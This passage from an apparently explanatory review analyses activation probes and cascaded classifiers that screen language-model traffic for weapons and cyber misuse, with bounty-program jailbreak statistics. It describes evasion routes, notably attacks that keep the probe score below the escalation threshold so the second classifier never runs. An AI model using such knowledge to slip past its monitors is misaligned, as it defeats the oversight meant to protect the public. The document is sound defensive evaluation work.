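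As a compromise, he fitted probes to about 3,000 varied requests he had labelled himself, none of them from the pairs, and set the thresholds on similar data. The results were more modest. In the main set, the probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On his three other sets of pairs, they blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones.

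David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on many public collections and tested them on a collection left out of training. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single-token probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench, one of the collections on which the performance of Wang and colleagues' probes had collapsed. Asking the model to classify the request first raised this to 0.91, although the average gain across collections was at most about four points. Asking it to label the input "A" or "B", without mentioning harm, worked about as well for ranking requests as asking whether the input was malicious, so the gain doesn't depend on alarming words in the instruction. David and Fomin, who work for the security company Zenity, don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

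Extra data also solved the length problem in the Gemini study, though more data helps most with the kinds of input it contains. Training an attention probe on long inputs reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%, but cost 22 times as much. The probe still missed 35.5% of the rewritten attacks.

Data may not be the only cause of false alarms either. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, point out that false alarms on sensitive biology terms persisted even after Anthropic's team had trained on a lot of harmless material from the field. They blame methods that let a few high-scoring tokens decide, including the rolling-window probe. Their own probe computes the average score in every 16-token window and then averages the eight highest:

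*z* = (1/8) × (sum of the eight highest window averages)

Training also penalizes the probe if its scores within a harmless exchange are uneven. He et al. report that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes of this type. The gain was much smaller on general high-stakes conversations.

One token with an extreme score could account for all eight windows used, because the windows overlap and the token raises the average of 16 of them. The penalty on uneven scores may discourage this.

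### Whether a second judge helps

The other common response is to use the probe in a cascade, with a language model as the second classifier. Kramár and colleagues found that such a combination did better than either classifier alone.

The figures above support this for rewritten attacks, since prompted Flash missed about half as many as the selected probe, but not for legitimate security work. Flash flagged 14.09% of short harmless security questions, about twice the probe's 6.71%, and 19.67% of the harmless conversations, compared with the probe's 11.48%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged fewer of both than Flash, but missed 33.87% of the rewritten attacks. The team tried eight other prompts with these models, and none reduced both kinds of error.

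A more capable judge might do better. Schwarz had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol label all 900 requests in his pairs, one at a time, and its labels matched his 94.2% of the time. In another test, Qwen 2.5 32B was given both requests of a pair together and picked out the harmful one in 144 of 151 pairs, regardless of their order. A deployed judge has a harder task, because real requests don't come paired with a harmless version.

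A second judge doesn't solve the earlier problem that two people can type the same words for different purposes. Schwarz suggests systems could use verified evidence of a user's role and authorization, along with rate limits and human review, but he didn't test any of these.

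## Probes combined with separate classifiers in deployed models

Anthropic's production system is a cascade in which a probe screens all traffic and passes only what it flags to an external classifier, which saves most of the compute the classifier would otherwise use. Combining the two can also be more accurate than using either alone, but only if they make different mistakes.

### Why two detectors can beat the better one

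In the earlier example of two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks, the system blocks an exchange if either detector flags it. This rule reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, because it includes those of both detectors. Averaging the two detectors' scores can reduce both kinds of error.

Suppose a detector's scores average 0 on harmless exchanges and 5 on harmful ones. Random errors in the scores follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1. To flag only 0.1% of harmless exchanges, the developer sets the threshold at 3.09. The detector then misses a harmful exchange whenever an error lowers its score by more than 1.91, which happens for 2.8% of harmful exchanges.

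Now average these scores with those of an equally good detector. Harmful exchanges still average 5, but errors in opposite directions cancel, so the standard deviation of the averaged score is

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' errors. It is 1 if they always make the same error and 0 if their errors are unrelated. At ρ = 0 the standard deviation falls to 0.71, and the developer can lower the threshold to 2.19 without causing more false alarms. A miss now requires an error of about four standard deviations.

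The table gives the share of harmful exchanges that the averaged score misses. The last column is for the original detector paired with a weaker one, which gives harmful exchanges an average score of only 4 and misses 18% of them on its own.

| Correlation between errors | Two equally good detectors | A good detector and a weaker one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

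Averaging in the weaker detector cuts misses from 2.8% to 0.05% if the two detectors' errors are unrelated, but raises them to 6.3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Whether a probe is worth adding to a classifier therefore depends on how correlated their errors are as well as on how good the probe is.

### Evidence that probes and classifiers make different mistakes

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues looked for such differences in the stored exchanges they had used to compare their all-layer probe with two external classifiers, one built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and a smaller one. They measured how similarly each pair of detectors ranked the exchanges, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The probe's ranking matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the two external classifiers' rankings matched each other.

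Low agreement alone doesn't show that the probe adds useful information, because a detector that gave random scores would also have low agreement with the others. But this probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier, so noise is unlikely to explain the result. Averaging the scores gives stronger evidence, since the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. They also did better than the two external classifiers together, although that pair takes more computing. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges used for the test, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it is. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

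A likely reason the probe's scores differed is that only the probe uses the protected model's activations. The training data can't explain the difference, because all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data.

In its post about the system, Anthropic also says that probes are harder to fool because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than tricking its final output, but it gives no measurements to support this. Bailey and colleagues manipulated such representations, though with more access than Claude's users have, and their attacks on one detector often fooled others. An attack aimed at both a probe and a classifier may therefore make their errors overlap more than they did on the stored exchanges.

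### One exchange in Anthropic's system

The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It handles an exchange as follows:

1. Sonnet 4.5 processes the prompt and writes its answer one token at a time. At every token, the probe computes a score from the activations.
2. If the score stays below a lenient threshold, the user receives the answer and no other detector runs. About 94.5% of traffic ends here.
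3. If the score crosses that threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. This happens to the other 5.5%.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

These are raw scores, or logits, to which the system has not yet applied σ. The formula for the final score is

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the system escalates an exchange when the probe's score is above 0 and refuses when the final score is above 2. (These thresholds are invented, and so are the scores in the table.)

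| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student's question about poisons | 3 | −4 | −0.15 | Escalated, then answered |
| A disguised request that the classifier finds hard to judge | 4 | 0.5 | 2.43 | Escalated, then refused |
| An attack that keeps the probe's score low | −1 | 8, if it had run | 3.05, if computed | Answered |

In the student's case, the classifier corrects the probe's false alarm, and the student never notices. The disguised request would have got past the classifier alone at the same threshold, but the probe's high score causes it to be blocked.

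Escalation doesn't inconvenience the user, so the probe can raise far more false alarms than it could if each one led to a refusal. Out of a million exchanges, the system would escalate about 55,000 and refuse about 500, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges would go ahead.

### Attacks that never reach the classifier

The last row of the table shows the weakness of the design. The classifier would have given the attack a very high score, and the combined score would have led to a refusal, but the exchange never reached the classifier. In general,

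share of attacks stopped = share escalated × share of escalated attacks refused

If the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the combined score stops 99% of those, the system stops about 94% of all attacks. A perfect classifier would raise this only to 95%. Combining two detectors that make different errors helps only with the attacks that the probe escalates.

The classifier runs only on exchanges the probe flags, so an attacker can avoid it by keeping the probe's score below the flagging threshold. That threshold is lower than one used for refusals would be, which makes it harder to stay under. The attacker also can't see the score and has to keep it low throughout the answer. Running the classifier on every exchange would remove this weakness but use much more compute.

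### Where the savings came from

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built three other systems before this one, and each tried to fix a problem with the one before.

The oldest was their own version of the 2025 design, with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Further testing revealed attacks in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own. Such attacks can make the protected model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

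The next system used a single exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. It checked answers with a larger model, so it took 50% more computing than the oldest system. To reduce the computing needed, the team built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The smaller one read everything and sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The final system replaced the smaller classifier with the probe.

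| System | Computing, with the oldest system as 100 | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system therefore needs about 40 times less computing than the single exchange classifier. Some of that saving has nothing to do with the probe. In the cascade of two classifiers, the smaller one cost about a third as much per exchange as the larger one, and the larger one read a tenth of the traffic. From the total of 27.8, we can work out that running the larger classifier on everything would cost about 64:

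27.8 / (1/3 + 1/10) ≈ 64

A newer classifier and more efficient software thus account for the drop from 150 to 64, a factor of about 2.3, though the paper gives a factor of three for this step. The rest comes from screening with the probe, which leaves the classifier only 5.5% of traffic to read. 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, which matches the published figure. The probe adds negligible computation, so screening alone reduces the total by a factor of about 18.

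In an experiment on stored data, a cascade of this kind beat the Haiku classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computing. A reduction that large requires escalating only about 1% of traffic, so to be more cautious, Anthropic set the live system to escalate a larger share. Anthropic says the live system uses roughly 1% as much computing as Claude Opus 4 when guarding that model, compared with 23.7% for the system it described in 2025.

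Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% of traffic with the 2025 system to 0.05% with the final one. That comparison makes the improvement look more impressive than it is, because the team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two systems in between refused less than the final one. The rates come from different periods, so small differences between them may mean little.

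The 0.05% figure comes from a "shadow deployment" on Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the system ran on real traffic and recorded its decisions without affecting users. The figure is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any that were harmful. It is probably close to the false positive rate, since almost all traffic is harmless.

### What the attackers found

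To test each system, Anthropic paid people to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. That is about one attempt every 30 seconds, which suggests that many were scripted. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a strategy that worked on all eight questions, so Anthropic reports that the system had no universal jailbreak.

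This is stricter than the usual definition of a universal jailbreak, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give at the start of their paper. The usual definition requires success on only a majority of questions. Any high-risk vulnerability meets that definition, because six out of eight is a majority, so the attackers found one universal jailbreak by the usual standard.

Four strategies worked on all eight questions against the oldest system and took an average of 27 hours to find. One strategy worked on all eight against the single exchange classifier and took 100 hours to find. In the bounty program, no strategy worked on all eight against the cascade of two classifiers.

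### How much the counts can prove

The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, about a quarter of the oldest system's rate. But that rate is based on only one discovery, and chance could easily have made it none or three. A confidence interval shows how much chance could have changed the result.

If discoveries are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When we expect λ discoveries, the probability of seeing exactly *k* is

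e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

A 95% interval contains the values of λ that fit the observed count reasonably well. For one discovery, the upper limit is the λ at which seeing one or none would have a probability of only 2.5%:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

The lower limit is the λ at which seeing at least one would have a probability of 2.5%:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025

Dividing both by 198 gives a range per thousand attempts of about 0.0001 to 0.028. The same calculation for all four systems gives:

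| System | Discoveries | Attempts | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals for the oldest and final systems overlap over most of their length, so the data are consistent with the final system being many times harder to break than the oldest one, or equally hard. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so comparing the two counts directly is useful. If every attempt on either system had the same chance of success, the final system would do this well or better, with at most one of the 14 discoveries, about 15% of the time, which is mild evidence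 of an improvement. The same calculation against the cascade of two classifiers gives about 52%, which is no evidence of an improvement. A second discovery would have raised the final system's rate to 0.010, above the rates of both systems in between.

The real uncertainty is larger because attempts aren't independent. One attacker who is close to success may send hundreds of small variations of the same idea, while another may send thousands of hopeless prompts.

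The systems also guarded different models during testing. The oldest guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Opus 4, and the final one guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that swapping Sonnet 3.7 for Opus 4 hardly affects the comparison, because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That argument is weaker for the final system, because its probe reads the activations of the model it protects.

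For the last two systems, Anthropic also changed the bounty program:

- It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for very detailed answers.
- It paid less for strategies that worked on only a few questions.
- It replaced four of the eight questions and gave attackers the old ones, with their grading criteria, to practise on.
- It let attackers use the model without spending credits.

Practice material and higher rewards should make discoveries more likely, so the later systems faced a harder test in this respect. Free access may have lowered the published rate by encouraging careless attempts, which increase the total without adding much risk. The fairest comparison is between the last two systems, which shared the new rules, and their counts show no difference. The results support the conclusion that the probe replaced a first stage that used much more computation, with no visible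 loss of robustness.

A bounty program also can't establish that no universal jailbreak exists. No participant found one that worked on all eight questions against the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty hunters have tested the final system less than that cascade, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak for it is weaker evidence that none exists.

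Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found during development and testing that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. They recommend testing the system end to end.

### Google's cascade

Cascades are much older than language models. In 2001 Viola and Jones used one to find objects in images quickly, with cheap early stages that rejected most of the picture. Kramár and colleagues applied the idea to cyber misuse of Gemini, with their selected probe as the first stage and a prompted language model as the second. They use two thresholds on the probe's score:

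- Below the lower threshold, the system treats the input as harmless.
- Above the upper threshold, it treats the input as an attack.
- Between them, the language model decides.

Anthropic's system sends every suspicious exchange to the classifier and combines the classifier's score with the probe's. Google's system relies on the probe alone when its score is clearly high or clearly low, and uses the language model's classification instead when the score is uncertain. An attack with a very low probe score gets past both designs.

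The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. That corresponds to sending Flash about 2% of all inputs, if those inputs are of typical length. Sending it about 8% brought the error below what either the probe or Flash could achieve alone. Beyond the best point, sending more inputs to Flash made the results worse. This would be expected if the probe is more reliable than Flash on inputs where the probe's score is extreme, because Flash would then overturn correct decisions.

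These gains are uncertain. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the settings they compared have overlapping error ranges, so the order of the methods may be due to chance. They also drew the curves by trying different thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best point look better than it is. They don't consider this a problem, because they varied only one setting. The overall error is the weighted measure described earlier, so a company that cared more about false alarms on security work might rank the methods differently.

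Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage did not help. Flash did better at every level of spending, even though the cost estimates left out the text Pro generates while reasoning.

Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed this work. But they measured error rates on test datasets and monitored only inputs, so their results don't show how often the live system wrongly flags users or how well a probe would work on Gemini's answers.

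### Probes for cyber misuse at Anthropic

Anthropic developed its combined system to block weapons-related misuse, but in 2026 it also began using probes against cyber misuse. It announced new protections, including "efficient probes for faster detection", in *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards released with the model in February. The company gave the model's growing skill as the reason. Opus 4.6 had solved nearly everything in Anthropic's cyber tests, so the tests could no longer measure further progress.

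Detecting misuse did not necessarily lead to blocking it. Fortune (2026) described the probes as a way to flag possible misuse while Claude is generating a response. Anthropic wrote that it might begin to block malicious traffic in real time, and acknowledged that this could hinder legitimate research and defensive work.

The company went further in sorting cyber requests for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it offered only to vetted partners. According to *Section 3: Cyber*, an outside summary of that model's system card, probes monitor three categories of use:

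| Category | Example | Anthropic's plan for later models open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing computer worms | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw | Block in most cases |
| Dual use | Finding security flaws | No blocking announced |

For Mythos Preview itself, a flag in any category does not stop the exchange, because the partners are defenders Anthropic has already vetted. This resembles Schwarz's suggestion that systems should use evidence about who the user is. Vetting helps when an attacker and a defender type the same words, which no detector can tell apart. It works only while the group of users is small enough to check.

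A model open to everyone needs automatic limits, which can affect what it can do. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 at most of the company's cyber tests without safeguards, but that the two performed about equally with them. The safeguards may therefore have held back some of the newer model's added ability, although this comparison can't separate the effect of probes from that of other measures. It also doesn't measure how many attackers the safeguards stop or how many security professionals they obstruct.

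### OpenAI's topic filter and outside testing

OpenAI has used a cascade that first checks only whether content is about biology. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote the 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes a fast classifier for this step. Biology content then goes to a second check that uses more compute.

The choice between a topic filter and a harm probe affects both computation and security. A topic filter escalates all biology homework, whereas a probe trained on harm can let most of it through. But a subject is easier to recognize than a harmful purpose, so the filter is less likely to miss an openly biological request. An attack that hides the subject completely could still get past the filter without triggering the more capable check.

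Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the research organization FAR.AI have tested Anthropic's classifier system by attacking versions of it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues thank all three for this work but don't identify the experts who found the universal jailbreaks in the earlier cascade.

The two government institutes also examined Opus 4.6 before its release, including the safeguards that Anthropic requires for models that might help people make weapons. Anthropic's account of these assessments lists the subjects covered but gives no results for the safeguards, so readers can't tell whether the testers got past them or how long it took.
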